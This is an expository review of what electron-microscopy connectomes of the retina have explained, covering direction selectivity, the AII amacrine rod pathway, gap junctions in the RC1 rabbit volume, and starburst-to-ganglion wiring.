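# What dense connectomic reconstructions of the retina did and did not explain

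## The retina, motion detection and maps from electron microscopy

The retina is a thin sheet of nervous tissue at the back of the eye. It turns light into electrical signals, processes them in several layers of neurons and sends the results to the brain through the optic nerve. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a piece of tissue and the connections between them. Since 2011 several groups have produced connectomes of small blocks of retina by cutting the tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick, imaging it with an electron microscope and tracing the cells from one slice to the next. Many of them hoped that a good enough map would show how the retina computes, especially how it detects the direction of motion. Physiologists had posed that problem precisely in the 1960s but had not solved it by recording alone.

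### From photoreceptor to optic nerve

A visual signal starts in the photoreceptors. Rods work in dim light, while cones work in bright light and support colour vision. Both pass their signals to bipolar cells, which carry them inward towards the ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons. The axons of the ganglion cells, the long fibres that carry their impulses, form the optic nerve. Signals pass between cells mostly at synapses, specialised sites where one neuron sends a chemical signal to another.

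Two other classes of neuron carry signals sideways across this direct path. Horizontal cells spread through the outer retina, the side nearer the photoreceptors, and modify the signal where photoreceptors meet bipolar cells. Amacrine cells contact bipolar cells, ganglion cells and one another in the inner retina. Most are inhibitory, meaning they make their targets less likely to respond.

The retina's cell bodies and connections lie in separate layers. Photoreceptor bodies fill the outer nuclear layer. The next layer is the outer plexiform layer, where photoreceptors connect with bipolar and horizontal cells. After that, the inner nuclear layer holds the bodies of bipolar cells, horizontal cells and most amacrine cells. Bipolar, amacrine and ganglion cells connect in the inner plexiform layer, and the ganglion cell bodies lie just beyond it. Helmstaedter, Briggman and colleagues (2013),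 in *Connectomic reconstruction of the inner plexiform layer in the mouse retina*, call the inner plexiform layer the main computational region of the mammalian retina, and most of the mapping has been done there.

Retinal neurons also differ in whether they are excited by an increase in light (On cells) or a decrease (Off cells). *New insights into retinal circuits through EM connectomics* (Sawant, Saha and colleagues, 2023) explains that the two types branch at different depths of the inner plexiform layer, with Off cells nearer the photoreceptors and On cells nearer the ganglion cell bodies. An On-Off ganglion cell branches at both depths and receives input from both kinds of bipolar cell. An anatomist can therefore use the depth of a cell's branches to guess whether brightening or darkening excites it, and to exclude partners whose branches never reach that depth. Sharing a depth is much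 weaker evidence of a connection, because the branches of two cells can mingle without connecting.

Each class contains many cell types, which are sets of neurons that share shape, connections, genes and responses. *Eyewire II* (Ströh, Ebert and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of around 130 retinal neuron types in most mammals, at least 80 per cent of them amacrine or ganglion cells. Cells of one type tend to be spaced regularly across the retina, in a pattern called a mosaic. Researchers can use this spacing to check a proposed type. If its cells crowd together in some places and leave gaps in others, it is probably a mixture of types.

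### The motion puzzle

In the early 1960s H. B. Barlow and colleagues found ganglion cells in the rabbit that fire vigorously when an object crosses their part of the visual field in one direction, called the preferred direction, and respond little or not at all when it crosses in the opposite, or null, direction. Preferred directions differ from cell to cell, so the cells together signal which way something is moving. Physiologists later found such cells in mice and primates. Their signals can help an animal stabilise its eyes and head relative to the scene, according to *RetINaBox* (2026), a paper about a teaching kit that models the retina.

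To map a cell's receptive field, the patch of the visual field in which light makes it fire, an experimenter switches a small stationary spot on and off at many points and notes where the cell responds. Barlow and Levick (1965), in *The Mechanism of Directionally Selective Units in Rabbit's Retina*, report that such a map does not predict the cell's preferred direction of motion. The preferred direction also stays the same when a black object replaces a white one, so the cell cannot simply be adding up responses from lopsided On and Off zones. Two cells with receptive fields in the same place could have opposite preferences, which rules out an optical cause. Barlow and Levick also found no steady change in response delay across the receptive field.

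Barlow and Levick next tested how small a part of the receptive field could still distinguish the two directions. They moved a black-and-white border behind a slit, exposing the cell to only a short stretch of the motion, and narrowed the slit until the cell's responses to the two directions no longer differed. In ten cells the limit lay between 6 and 24 minutes of arc (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree), although whole receptive fields measured three degrees or more. The position of the slit hardly mattered. They concluded that the field contains perhaps a dozen or more small subunits, each of which detects the order in which light reaches two neighbouring regions.

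They considered two ways a subunit could do this. Suppose the preferred direction runs from region A to region B. In a conjunction scheme, A sends a delayed excitatory signal sideways to B's output, which responds only if that signal arrives together with B's own. Only motion from A to B produces this coincidence. In a veto scheme, B sends inhibition sideways to A's output. If a moving object reaches B first, the inhibition is in place when A becomes active and cancels A's signal. If the object reaches A first, A's signal gets through before the inhibition arrives. The veto needs no special delay line, provided inhibition lasts longer than excitation.

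To choose between the schemes, they lit two narrow slits separately and then in sequence. In one test, with the slits 17 minutes of arc apart, one slit alone produced 5.1 impulses on average and the other 3.2, for a sum of 8.3. Lighting them in the null order produced only 1.6, which is hard to explain without inhibition. Two other observations also suggested inhibition. A spot that moved steadily in the null direction produced no impulses, but if it paused and then moved on, the cell fired, as though the inhibition had worn off during the pause. And at the edge of the receptive field where preferred motion enters, small movements in either direction made the cell fire. The veto scheme accounts for this because the inhibition that should silence the edge during null motion comes from the region just inside it, which a spot confined to the edge never touches.

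The evidence for a pure veto was less clear. In the same two-slit test, the preferred order produced 13.9 impulses, well above the sum of 8.3, so preferred motion seemed to add some excitation. Barlow and Levick acknowledged this facilitation but judged it less important than the inhibition, and they warned that individual responses varied a great deal. Both schemes remain standard models. *A common directional tuning mechanism of Drosophila motion-sensing neurons*, a paper on the fruit fly, contrasts the Barlow-Levick detector, which suppresses null motion, with the Hassenstein-Reichardt detector, which enhances preferred motion.

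Recordings had revealed the logic of the computation with some accuracy, but Barlow and Levick misidentified the cells that carried the veto. They provisionally proposed the horizontal cells and noted that anatomists could test this. During null motion, the ganglion cell may stay silent throughout, yet each region that the object crosses still inhibits the next one. They reasoned that the inhibitory signal must therefore leave the direct path before the point where the veto blocks it. This suggested a connection from photoreceptors to bipolar cells, and horizontal cells were known to extend sideways at that level. The main source of the inhibition is instead the starburst cell, an amacrine cell with radiating dendrites (the branches of a neuron), as Briggman, Helmstaedter and Denk (2011) note in *Wiring specificity in the direction-selectivity circuit of the retina*.

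### Why the retina was a favourable place to look

A wiring map could in principle correct that sort of mistake, and the retina is among the easiest parts of the nervous system to map. Sigulinsky, Pfeiffer and Jones (2024), in *Retinal Connectomics*, note that it packs a complex network into a few hundred micrometres, whereas a comparable network elsewhere in the brain would fill a far larger volume. An anatomist can tell roughly what a cell does from its position in the layers, before any tracing begins. The input is light, which an experimenter can control exactly, and the output leaves through a single class of cell.

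A dissected retina also keeps responding to patterns projected onto its photoreceptors if it is kept in warm, oxygenated saline. Briggman and colleagues loaded ganglion cells with a dye whose fluorescence changes with the cell's calcium level, a sign of activity, and recorded their responses to bars moving in eight directions. They then fixed the same piece of tissue for electron microscopy and used its blood vessels as landmarks to find the recorded cells again. They needed the recordings because a direction-selective ganglion cell's preferred direction cannot be determined from the shape of its dendrites.

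Despite these advantages, the wiring diagram is still incomplete. Sigulinsky and colleagues give the example that if someone injected current at a single synapse of one rod, nobody could list everywhere the current would go.

### Cutting, imaging and tracing

Electron microscopy is necessary because the thinnest branches of retinal neurons are only a few tens of nanometres across, far too thin for an ordinary light microscope to resolve. Briggman and colleagues found places where a starburst cell and a ganglion cell passed within tens of nanometres of each other, separated by a thin sheet of glia, the supporting tissue. The two cells would probably have seemed to touch under a light microscope.

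Anatomists have reconstructed retinal tissue from electron micrographs since the 1950s. At first they photographed each section on film, assembled the series by hand and marked up the cells one at a time, which limited them to small cells and small pieces of tissue. Automation later made larger reconstructions possible. Experimenters now begin by fixing the tissue chemically, then stain it with heavy metals, which scatter electrons and so provide contrast, and embed it in hard resin.

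The tissue can be cut before or during imaging. For *Eyewire II*, Ströh and colleagues cut about 4,000 sections, each 40 to 45 nanometres thick, before they began imaging; by mid-2026 they had imaged 2,064. In *Serial Block-Face Scanning Electron Microscopy to Reconstruct Three-Dimensional Tissue Nanostructure* (2004), Denk and Horstmann instead put the knife inside the microscope, which repeatedly images the exposed face of the block and shaves off a thin slice. Successive images are easier to align because the block stays in place, but the resolution is often somewhat lower. Sigulinsky and colleagues still recommend transmission microscopy, which passes electrons through separate sections, for the finest detail. That detail includes gap junctions, the channels through which current flows directly from one cell to another.

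Each layer usually needs several overlapping images. For their recorded retina, Briggman and colleagues imaged 13,000 successive block faces, each as a mosaic of seven images. The block measured 350 by 300 by 60 micrometres, and the dataset contained about a trillion volume elements (voxels). Software then aligned the stack by estimating the shift between each image and its neighbours, within a layer and between adjacent layers, and finding the positions that best fitted all the estimates.

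Imaging produces a block of grey voxels in which no cells are marked yet. One way to reconstruct the cells is by hand. A person follows a branch through the stack and places points along its middle, which form a skeleton, a three-dimensional line drawing of the cell. People make mistakes where a branch is hard to follow, so Helmstaedter, Briggman and Denk (2011), in *High-accuracy neurite reconstruction for high-throughput neuroanatomy*, had several tracers follow the same branch and merged their skeletons into a consensus. The other way is segmentation, in which a neural network learns to recognise cell boundaries and a program groups the voxels inside them into objects. Segmentation recovers a cell's volume and surface, so it can be used to measure contacts between cells, which a skeleton alone doesn't allow. But small errors can seriously distort the reconstruction, because a gap in one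 membrane can merge two neurons and a misjudged thin stretch can split a neuron in two.

Proofreading, the human correction of these merges and splits, takes up much of the labour in making a modern map. In *Eyewire II* the median bipolar cell needed no edits and the median ganglion cell needed 41. In *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) call proofreading the rate-limiting step in synapse-level mapping. They have collected more than 716,000 expert corrections to train programs that could take over part of the work.

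### One stain for outlines, another for synapses

The choice of stain limited what anyone could conclude from the early retinal maps. Briggman and colleagues used both main types. For the retina they had recorded from, they bathed the living tissue in horseradish peroxidase, an enzyme that stayed outside the cells. After fixation they added a chemical that the enzyme converts into a deposit, and they darkened the deposit with osmium and lead. This makes the cell surfaces dark while the interiors look almost empty, so a person tracing a thin branch has few distractions and a program has fewer dark structures to mistake for a boundary.

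The empty interiors also make synapses harder to identify. To identify a chemical synapse with confidence, an anatomist looks for vesicles (small packets of transmitter) gathered at the membrane of the sending cell and a dark thickening where the two cells meet. The surface stain marks neither, so it shows only contacts, places where two cells touch, which may or may not be synapses. Briggman and colleagues therefore stained a second retina with the conventional combination of osmium, uranium and lead, which penetrates the cells and makes vesicles and thickenings visible. They used this retina to check whether the contacts in the first were likely to be synapses.

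Helmstaedter and colleagues used a surface stain for their 2013 map and wrote that they had to "trade traceability for synapse identification". They measured the area of each contact and used a conventionally stained sample to estimate how likely a contact of that size was to be a synapse. Contact data can rule out a chemical synapse between cells that never touch, but contact alone doesn't show that two cells share one.

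Better segmentation has since made that trade-off largely unnecessary, and *Eyewire II* uses a stain that shows synapses throughout. Programs still detect some kinds of synapse more reliably than others, however. Kim, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Connectome of a human foveal retina*, compared automatic detection with manual annotation in a block from the fovea, the small central region of sharpest vision. Bipolar cells release transmitter at dark plates called ribbons, and 93.5 per cent of the ribbons that the program marked in a sample of these cells were real. Of the ordinary synapses it marked in one amacrine type, 76 per cent were real. Errors in amacrine cells are more worrying because these cells provide most of the inhibition in the inner retina.

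### Dense and selective tracing

In selective tracing, researchers trace only the cells in an imaged block that bear on their question. Briggman and colleagues traced six direction-selective ganglion cells and 24 starburst cells, and left most of the other neurons in their block untraced. In dense reconstruction, researchers trace all the neurons in the block. Helmstaedter and colleagues did this for their 2013 map, which covers 950 neurons.

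Selective tracing takes far less work and can settle a well-posed question, but it finds only the partners that someone thought to look for. A dense map can reveal unexpected cell types and show how common each type is. It can also show that a connection is absent from that piece of tissue, if every bipolar cell in the block is mapped and one type never touches a given ganglion cell. But a dense map can still be incomplete, because a small block cuts off the branches of large neurons at its edges, as happened to every ganglion cell in the 2013 volume. Such a map can miss very large amacrine cells altogether.

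### What it means to explain function

Claims that a connectome explains what the retina does can mean different things. The most modest claim is that it lists the cell types, how many cells of each there are, and which ones connect. Ströh and colleagues describe their aim partly in these terms. Researchers can confirm such a list from mosaics and genetic data, without recording responses to light. But a complete list would not by itself explain why one ganglion cell fires for leftward motion and its neighbour for upward motion.

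A stronger claim is that a map identifies the mechanism of a response physiologists already know. Researchers then use the wiring to choose between candidate circuits. The veto scheme requires inhibition that acts from one side, so a map can show whether inhibitory cells on the null side make more synapses than those on the preferred side. If they do, part of the mechanism lies in the wiring. If the numbers are equal, the scheme could still be right, because synapses of unequal strength could produce the same imbalance in a structurally symmetric circuit, as Briggman and colleagues point out. The veto depends on synaptic strength and on how quickly signals rise and decay, neither of which a map of contacts or synapses directly measures.

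The most demanding claim is a prediction of how a cell will respond, made from the wiring alone before anyone has recorded from it. Such a prediction can't be fitted to a known answer, and a single good recording can prove it wrong. Helmstaedter and colleagues made a claim of each kind in 2013. They described a new type of bipolar cell, proposed a mechanism for a known response in a ganglion cell that detects localised motion, and predicted that another ganglion cell, whose responses nobody had yet matched to its shape in the mouse, would be sensitive to motion.

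## The night-vision pathway, traced by hand and then mapped densely

Rods can respond to single photons. In the mid-1970s, E. V. Famiglietti and Helga Kolb worked out how rod signals cross the inner retina by tracing cells by hand through serial sections of cat retina. According to *The AII amacrine cell connectome* (Marc, Anderson and colleagues, 2014), the tracing showed that rods and cones had separate bipolar cells and that the rod bipolar cells made no synapses on ganglion cells, which left no obvious route from the rods to the brain. The tracing also showed that a small amacrine cell, the AII ("A-two"), collects signals from rod bipolar cells and passes them to cone bipolar cells, which do connect to ganglion cells. Rod signals therefore travel the last part of the way along the cone pathway.

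### One signal for On and Off cells

The AII cell serves both On and Off ganglion cells because its two kinds of output have opposite effects. Rods release transmitter steadily in darkness and release less in light. *A Computational Study on the Role of Gap Junctions* notes that the synapse from rod to rod bipolar cell inverts the signal. Light therefore excites the rod bipolar cell, which releases glutamate, an excitatory transmitter, onto the AII cell and excites it too.

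From there the signal divides. In the On half of the inner plexiform layer, gap junctions join the AII cell's lower dendrites to On cone bipolar cells. Current passes through these junctions without changing sign, so light makes the bipolar cells more active, and they excite On ganglion cells. In the Off half, swellings on the AII cell called lobules release the inhibitory transmitter glycine onto Off cone bipolar cells and some Off ganglion cells, so light suppresses the Off pathway. When the light dims, the inhibition falls and the Off ganglion cells respond.

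Marc and colleagues argue that the detour also makes night vision more sensitive. In most other vertebrates, rods share bipolar cells with cones, and their signals cross two amplifying synapses on the way to a ganglion cell. If each synapse multiplies the signal by *n*, the total gain is *n*². The mammalian route to On ganglion cells has three such synapses (rod to rod bipolar cell, rod bipolar cell to AII cell, cone bipolar cell to ganglion cell), so the gain is *n*³.

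Rod signals also take other routes. *Rod and cone interactions in the retina* describes gap junctions that carry them directly into cones, and some Off bipolar cells that take input from both rods and cones. But the AII route seems to dominate in the dimmest light. Marc and colleagues cite experiments in which strychnine, a drug that blocks glycine receptors, abolished the responses of Off ganglion cells at the threshold of vision.

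Hand tracing thus explained how a signal of known importance crosses the retina, though it did not alone explain which synapses preserve the signal and which invert it. An electron micrograph can show a synapse between a rod and a rod bipolar cell, but it took physiology and chemistry to show that this synapse inverts the signal and that the AII cell releases glycine.

### The rabbit volume RC1

In 1992, Strettoi and colleagues tabulated the synapses of a single rabbit AII cell. By then the circuit was familiar enough to serve as a test for new methods, and in *Exploring the retinal connectome*, Anderson, Jones and colleagues (2011) used it to test their new volume, RC1. They reasoned that if RC1 did not quickly reproduce the known connections, it would be little use for finding unknown ones.

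RC1 is a column of rabbit retina 0.25 millimetres across, running from the inner nuclear layer to the ganglion cells. Anderson and colleagues cut it by hand into 370 sections, each 70 to 90 nanometres thick, and imaged 341 of them with a transmission electron microscope. The imaging took five months and produced more than 350,000 pictures at 2.18 nanometres per pixel, totalling 16.5 terabytes.

They treated the remaining 29 sections with antibodies against small molecules, including glutamate and the retina's two main inhibitory transmitters, GABA and glycine. By lining these sections up with the neighbouring micrographs, they could often tell which transmitter a cell used before they had traced it. One marker, a compound that enters neurons through open channels, also gave a rough record of activity. Before killing the rabbit, they injected the compound into its eye and showed the animal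 flickering blue and yellow light for 90 minutes.

People traced RC1's cells and marked its synapses by hand, and they have not finished, so it is not a dense reconstruction in the strict sense. By 2014 they had made about 890,000 annotations and identified about 600 neurons. Marc and colleagues had mapped large parts of all 39 AII cells in the column and essentially completed five.

### Why RC1 shows gap junctions

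Most retinal volumes do not reliably show gap junctions, which carry half of the AII cell's output. A thin space normally separates neighbouring neurons, but at a gap junction the two membranes press together and the space seems to vanish. Under high magnification, the junction appears as five alternating dark and light layers, 12 to 13 nanometres wide in total. In RC1 this width spans about six pixels, too few to separate the layers but enough to show a single dark band with no gap in it.

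The mouse volume that Helmstaedter and colleagues mapped in 2013 has voxels 16.5 nanometres across and 25 deep, according to the 2024 review by Sigulinsky and colleagues. A whole gap junction is narrower than one of these voxels, so it looks much like any other place where two membranes meet. Chemical synapses are easier to find at that resolution because their clusters of vesicles are far larger.

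The angle of the cut also matters, because a junction that slants through a section blurs and can look just like an adherens junction, which holds two cells together but passes no current. In doubtful cases, Anderson and colleagues returned the section to the microscope, tilted it until the membranes were edge-on, and re-imaged it at about 0.3 nanometres per pixel. They could do this because they had kept the sections, whereas block-face imaging destroys each slice.

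### At least 28 classes of partner

In 2011 Anderson and colleagues counted 12 classes of neuron that exchange signals with the AII cell. After three more years of tracing, Marc and colleagues counted at least 28, with 36 kinds of contact among them. They knew of no other neuron in any nervous system with such varied connections. Their list includes every class of bipolar cell they had identified, two classes of Off ganglion cell, and many amacrine cells that use GABA or glycine.

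They also calculated that almost half of the retina's neuron classes connect directly to an AII cell, based on an estimate of about 60 classes in total. Ströh and colleagues cite a more recent figure of around 130, so the true share may be much smaller.

The five completed cells each received input from between 9 and 17 rod bipolar cells, yet each had close to 76 ribbon synapses from them, with a standard deviation of only 3. Development seems to control the number of synapses more tightly than the number of partners. Five cells is a small sample, though, and earlier counts in the mouse had found no such difference.

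RC1 also shows how selectively the AII cell connects to the cells it touches. Marc and colleagues checked 11 places where an AII cell's lower dendrites touched a ganglion cell, often for several micrometres, and found no synapse or junction at any of them. Elsewhere one Off ganglion cell dendrite passed 23 AII lobules, and all 23 made synapses on it.

Surprisingly, synapses from amacrine cells covered about eight times the area of those from rod bipolar cells on the AII cell's lower dendrites. If area is a fair guide to strength, the AII cell receives much more inhibition than rod signal. Marc and colleagues traced much of this inhibition to cone-driven cells and suggested that it helps shut down the rod pathway as the light grows brighter. They inferred this role from anatomy and did not test it.

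The available recordings don't always match the map. Off bipolar cells in RC1 receive many more glycine synapses than Off ganglion cells do, which suggests that the AII cell acts mainly through the bipolar cells. But when Arman and Sampath blocked glycine in the mouse retina in 2012, the light responses of Off bipolar cells did not change, but the thresholds of Off ganglion cells did. The AII cell's direct synapses on ganglion cells may therefore matter more in dim light than their number suggests, at least in mice. Marc and colleagues had no explanation for the mismatch.

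Anatomists can agree on where a synapse is and still disagree about whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell. A dopamine-releasing amacrine cell makes a few very large synapses near the AII cell body. Marc and colleagues found glutamate but no GABA in the rabbit cells, so they classed the input as excitatory, whereas researchers working in mice have found that the equivalent cells inhibit AII cells with GABA.

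### Gap junctions between bipolar cells

The textbook circuit has one important set of gap junctions in the inner retina, between AII cells and On cone bipolar cells. Experiments support their role, since mice that lack the proteins needed to build them have badly impaired rod signalling. In 2020 Sigulinsky, Anderson and colleagues counted the gap junctions of 37 On cone bipolar cells from seven classes in RC1 (*Network Architecture of Gap Junctional Coupling among Parallel Processing Channels*). Of the 1,339 they found, only 30 per cent involved AII cells. Another 62 per cent joined On cone bipolar cells to one another, mostly between different classes, and the rest led to other amacrine cells.

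These counts include many unconfirmed junctions. Sigulinsky and colleagues were certain of 484. The others lay at angles that made them hard to confirm, and across this and earlier studies, re-imaging had ruled out 41 of 160 such candidates. The main result would probably hold with a similar error rate. Even if a quarter of the unconfirmed junctions were false, and all of those were between two cone bipolar cells, junctions between cone bipolar cells would still outnumber junctions with AII cells.

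The AII cells' coupling to On cone bipolar cells was very uneven. Three of the seven bipolar cell classes accounted for more than 86 per cent of the gap junctions. A fourth class had almost none, and a fifth, CBb3, had none. To check that they had not missed any, Sigulinsky and colleagues re-imaged six places where a CBb3 cell touched an AII cell's lower dendrites, and found no gap junctions.

This corrected the 2014 paper, in which Marc and colleagues had reported that AII cells form gap junctions with every On cone bipolar cell they meet in the On layer. They had called the wiring effectively errorless, with 1,773 proper connections and no improper ones. One of the rules they used to define an error was wrong, though the wiring may well be that precise. The revised pattern probably holds beyond the one rabbit studied, since in the mouse, too, three types of On cone bipolar cell receive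 most of the AII cells' output and one type receives none.

Rod signals could still reach CBb3 cells indirectly, through neighbouring bipolar cells that do couple to AII cells. RC1's chemical markers are some evidence that these routes are open. Bipolar cells do not use glycine as a transmitter, but it can leak into them from amacrine cells through gap junctions. Sigulinsky and colleagues found raised glycine in 98 of the 99 On cone bipolar cells they measured, including all 20 CBb3 cells. The glycine in the CBb3 cells must have come through other bipolar cells or through amacrine cells other than the AII.

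A leak of small molecules between cells does not show how much current flows or when, and dopamine and light can change the coupling without changing the anatomy. The function of these connections was also unclear. *Differential Contribution of Gap Junctions to the Membrane Properties*, a study of rat bipolar cells, noted that there was strong anatomical evidence for gap junctions between types of cone bipolar cell but virtually no information about their function.

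Recordings have begun to supply some. *Hierarchical retinal computations rely on hybrid chemical-electrical signaling* describes a type of mouse bipolar cell that responds best to vertical bars far larger than its dendrites, and presents evidence that this preference depends on gap junctions. In 2026 Yao Xue and colleagues at Yale recorded from bipolar cells in intact mouse and human retinas. According to mivision, an eye-care magazine, they found that one type drives an electrical network among the others. Neuroscience News' *Your Eyes Are More Connected Than Textbooks Claim* identifies that type as BC6, one of the three mouse types that take most of the AII cells' output, and suggests that the network helps with vision in very dim light. These results make it much more likely that the junctions in RC1 carry useful signals, but they don't establish what each of the rabbit's many pairings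 does.

### The source of the AII cell's surround

Most of the AII cell's newly found partners still have no established role. Researchers found the clearest exception by starting with a known response and looking for its cause. Light at the centre of an AII cell's receptive field excites the cell, while light farther out, in the surround, inhibits it. Earlier recordings had shown that this inhibition uses GABA and disappears under tetrodotoxin, which stops most neurons from firing impulses. The inhibition therefore had to come from an amacrine cell that fires impulses, but nobody knew which one.

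Park, Lieberman and colleagues (2020), in *Connectomic analysis reveals an interneuron with an integral role*, searched for this interneuron in a block of mouse retina. They traced three AII cells, each of which received about 173 synapses from rod bipolar cells and 177 from amacrine cells. About 90 per cent of the amacrine synapses were on the lower dendrites. They followed 63 of these back towards their source. Sixty-one led to axons that ran out of the block, and the other two led to nearly complete cells of a single type. Both the axons and the two cells sent more than 80 per cent of their output to AII cells and most of the rest to rod bipolar cells.

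The two cells received bipolar input only from On cells, so their wiring predicted a pure On response. They had dendrites in both the On and the Off layers, and depth alone would have suggested that they respond to both brightening and darkening, but some On bipolar cells make synapses along their axons on the way through the Off layer. Park and colleagues recognised the shape as that of the NOS-1 cell, an amacrine cell named after an enzyme that makes nitric oxide. They could label NOS-1 cells genetically in living retinas, and when they recorded from them, the cells fired impulses for brightening and fell silent for darkening. The prediction was not wholly blind, since Park and colleagues also cite earlier work describing NOS-1 as a spiking On cell.

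They then tested the connection in two experiments. In the first, they killed the labelled cells with a toxin gene, and the inhibition that large spots of light normally produce in AII cells fell sharply. In the second, they made the labelled cells sensitive to blue light and blocked the normal signals from the photoreceptors. A blue flash made NOS-1 cells fire within a few milliseconds, and inhibitory currents appeared in AII cells a few milliseconds later. Tetrodotoxin and a drug that blocks GABA receptors each abolished these currents.

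The case is strong but has gaps. The toxin also killed a second type, NOS-2, which carries the same label. NOS-2 is an unlikely source, because it does not fire impulses and its dendrites lie at a depth where AII cells receive no amacrine synapses. Park and colleagues' estimate that NOS-1 cells supply about 90 per cent of the AII cell's inhibitory synapses assumes that all the axons cut off at the edge of the block belong to that type. They measured the surround in dim light but recorded from NOS-1 cells only in bright light, because the laser they used to find the cells partly bleached the rods. The circuit may also differ in the rabbit, where Marc and colleagues found at least three classes of inhibitory cell on the same dendrites, including one that uses glycine.

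## 2011: How starburst cells connect to direction-selective ganglion cells

In 2011, Briggman, Helmstaedter and Denk studied direction selectivity much as Park and colleagues would work nine years later, starting with recorded responses and tracing their source through the tissue. Physiologists already knew that starburst cells supply most of the inhibition that Barlow and Levick had inferred. They did not know how a cell whose dendrites spread evenly in all directions could inhibit a ganglion cell during motion in one direction but hardly at all in the opposite direction.

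### What recordings had already shown

A starburst cell has no separate axon and releases transmitter from swellings, called varicosities, along the outer third of its dendrites. Besides GABA, it releases acetylcholine, which excites ganglion cells. When experimenters destroy starburst cells, ganglion cells lose their direction selectivity.

In 2002 Fried, Münch and Werblin recorded from pairs of starburst and ganglion cells. Inhibition was stronger when the starburst cell body lay on the ganglion cell's null side, the side from which an object moving in the null direction approaches. In the same year Euler, Detwiler and Denk measured calcium inside starburst dendrites. The signal was larger when a stimulus moved outward, from the cell body towards the dendrite's tip, than when it moved inward. Calcium triggers transmitter release, so each dendrite probably releases most during outward motion.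 A single starburst cell therefore has many preferred directions, one for each direction its dendrites point.

These two findings suggest a circuit for direction selectivity. Suppose a ganglion cell fires for rightward motion, so its null direction is leftward and its null side is on the right. A starburst cell on the right connects to it through dendrites that point left. Those dendrites release the most GABA during leftward motion, when the ganglion cell should be silent.

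Stimulating a whole starburst cell gives a measure of only the total inhibition that reaches the ganglion cell, so the recordings could not show whether null-side cells make more synapses or stronger ones. It was also unclear whether the connection depended on the position of the starburst cell body or the direction of the individual dendrite. The two are usually linked, because a starburst cell to the right of a ganglion cell mostly reaches it with left-pointing dendrites. Light microscopy had given conflicting results. Fried and colleagues had found more close approaches between dendrites when the starburst cell lay on the null side, but three other studies had found no asymmetry.

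### Recording first, then tracing

Briggman and colleagues recorded calcium signals from 634 cell bodies in a patch of mouse retina 300 micrometres square. They showed the retina a bar of light moving at half a millimetre per second, five times in each of eight directions. To find a cell's preferred direction, they represented its average response to each direction as an arrow pointing that way, with a length proportional to the response, and took the direction of the arrows' sum.

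Twenty-five of the cells were On-Off direction-selective ganglion cells. Their preferred directions fell into four groups at right angles, which Briggman and colleagues labelled north (six cells), east (eight), south (seven) and west (four). They traced six ganglion cells in electron micrographs of this tissue, including at least one from each group. The micrographs form a dataset called e2198, which other researchers later reused.

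To find the starburst cells, they picked 24 places where a varicosity wrapped around a dendrite of one of these ganglion cells, and followed each varicosity back to its cell body. All 24 belonged to starburst cells, 11 On and 13 Off. That was about 11 per cent of the starburst cells in the block.

Choosing cells this way may have overrepresented starburst cells in well-connected positions, because each was chosen for having a synapse on one of the six ganglion cells. But the starburst cells also overlapped ganglion cells that played no part in their selection, and those pairs provide a fairer comparison.

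### Recognising synapses by their shape

Because the stain in e2198 did not show vesicles, Briggman and colleagues identified synapses by shape. Earlier microscopy had established that a starburst varicosity wraps around the ganglion cell dendrite at a synapse. The team inspected all 9,260 places where the skeletons of a starburst cell and a ganglion cell came within 1.5 micrometres of each other. At 831 of them, a varicosity touched the ganglion cell, and the team counted these as probable synapses. At another 2,650, a thin stretch of starburst dendrite touched the ganglion cell. The team called these contacts incidental, since the dendrites of the two cell types run together in bundles, where some contact is almost unavoidable.

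They tested this rule in their second, conventionally stained retina. All 43 varicose contacts they examined there had the features of a synapse, and none of the incidental contacts they saw did. With only 43 contacts checked, the rule could still be wrong a few per cent of the time, but errors at that rate would not matter much because the pattern they found was so lopsided.

### The direction of a dendrite

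For each synapse, Briggman and colleagues measured the direction of a line from the starburst cell body to the synapse. They called this the dendrite angle and compared it with the ganglion cell's preferred direction.

For example, let 0° be rightward and let angles increase anticlockwise. A ganglion cell has a preferred direction of 0° and a null direction of 180°. A starburst cell to its right sends a dendrite leftward at 170° and makes a synapse on the ganglion cell. The dendrite angle differs from the preferred direction by 170°, so outward motion along the dendrite is only 10° from the null direction, and the synapse will deliver GABA when the ganglion cell should be suppressed. If a starburst cell on the left sent a dendrite rightward at 10° and made a synapse on the same ganglion cell, the difference would be only 10°, and the synapse would inhibit the ganglion cell during motion near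 its preferred direction.

Across the 831 synapses, the average difference was 165.2°, close to the 180° expected if the directions were exactly opposite. The angles varied widely, with a standard deviation of 51.7°. If each dendrite connected only to ganglion cells with the nearest of the four null directions, the angles would spread evenly over 45° on either side of that direction, and the standard deviation would be about 26°. If dendrites connected to ganglion cells regardless of direction, it would be about 104°. Some of the scatter came from dendrites that pointed between two of the four null directions and sometimes made synapses on ganglion cells of more than one group.

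The positions of the cell bodies gave a similar result. Starburst cells within 45° of the null side supplied 524 of the synapses, and those within 45° of the preferred side supplied 41. The method of choosing starburst cells may have exaggerated this ratio of almost 13 to one, but it is unlikely to have created the asymmetry. The difference in synapse number therefore provides a structural basis for the stronger inhibition that Fried and colleagues recorded from the null side. Individual null-side synapses could also be stronger, but counting synapses doesn't measure their strength.

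The remaining 266 synapses came from starburst cells off to one side, which allowed the effect of the dendrite's direction to be separated from that of the cell body's position. If a starburst cell sat directly above the ganglion cell in the example, the line from its cell body to the ganglion cell body would point straight down, at 270°, which is 90° from both the null and the preferred direction. Suppose one of its dendrites ran down and to the left at 240°, another ran down and to the right at 300°, and both crossed the ganglion cell's branches. The two dendrites would be equally likely to connect if only the cell body's position mattered, but if the dendrite's direction mattered, the 240° dendrite would be more likely to connect because it lies 60° from the null direction and the other lies 120° from it.

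For starburst cells in these intermediate positions, Briggman and colleagues found that 75.2 per cent of the synapses were on dendrites that leaned towards the null direction, compared with about half expected under the cell-body rule. On average, the connected dendrites ran 24.3° closer to the null direction than the line between the cell bodies. All 3,481 contacts taken together, including incidental ones, showed no such bias, so the starburst dendrites did not simply have more opportunities to connect on that side.

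### Why branch overlap would not have been enough

This is probably the clearest case in the retina where a wiring map explains function. Starburst cells are almost radially symmetric, and their dendrites run alongside those of ganglion cells from all four groups, so an anatomist who knew only the cells' shapes and overlap would have wrongly predicted that each starburst dendrite contacts all four groups about equally.

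Individual cells show how wrong that estimate would be. Briggman and colleagues examined one On and one Off starburst cell that each overlapped all six ganglion cells. Their north-pointing dendrites mostly made synapses on the ganglion cell that preferred southward motion, and crossed large parts of an east-preferring and a west-preferring cell without making synapses on them. Across the whole sample, only 9 per cent of close approaches were probable synapses.

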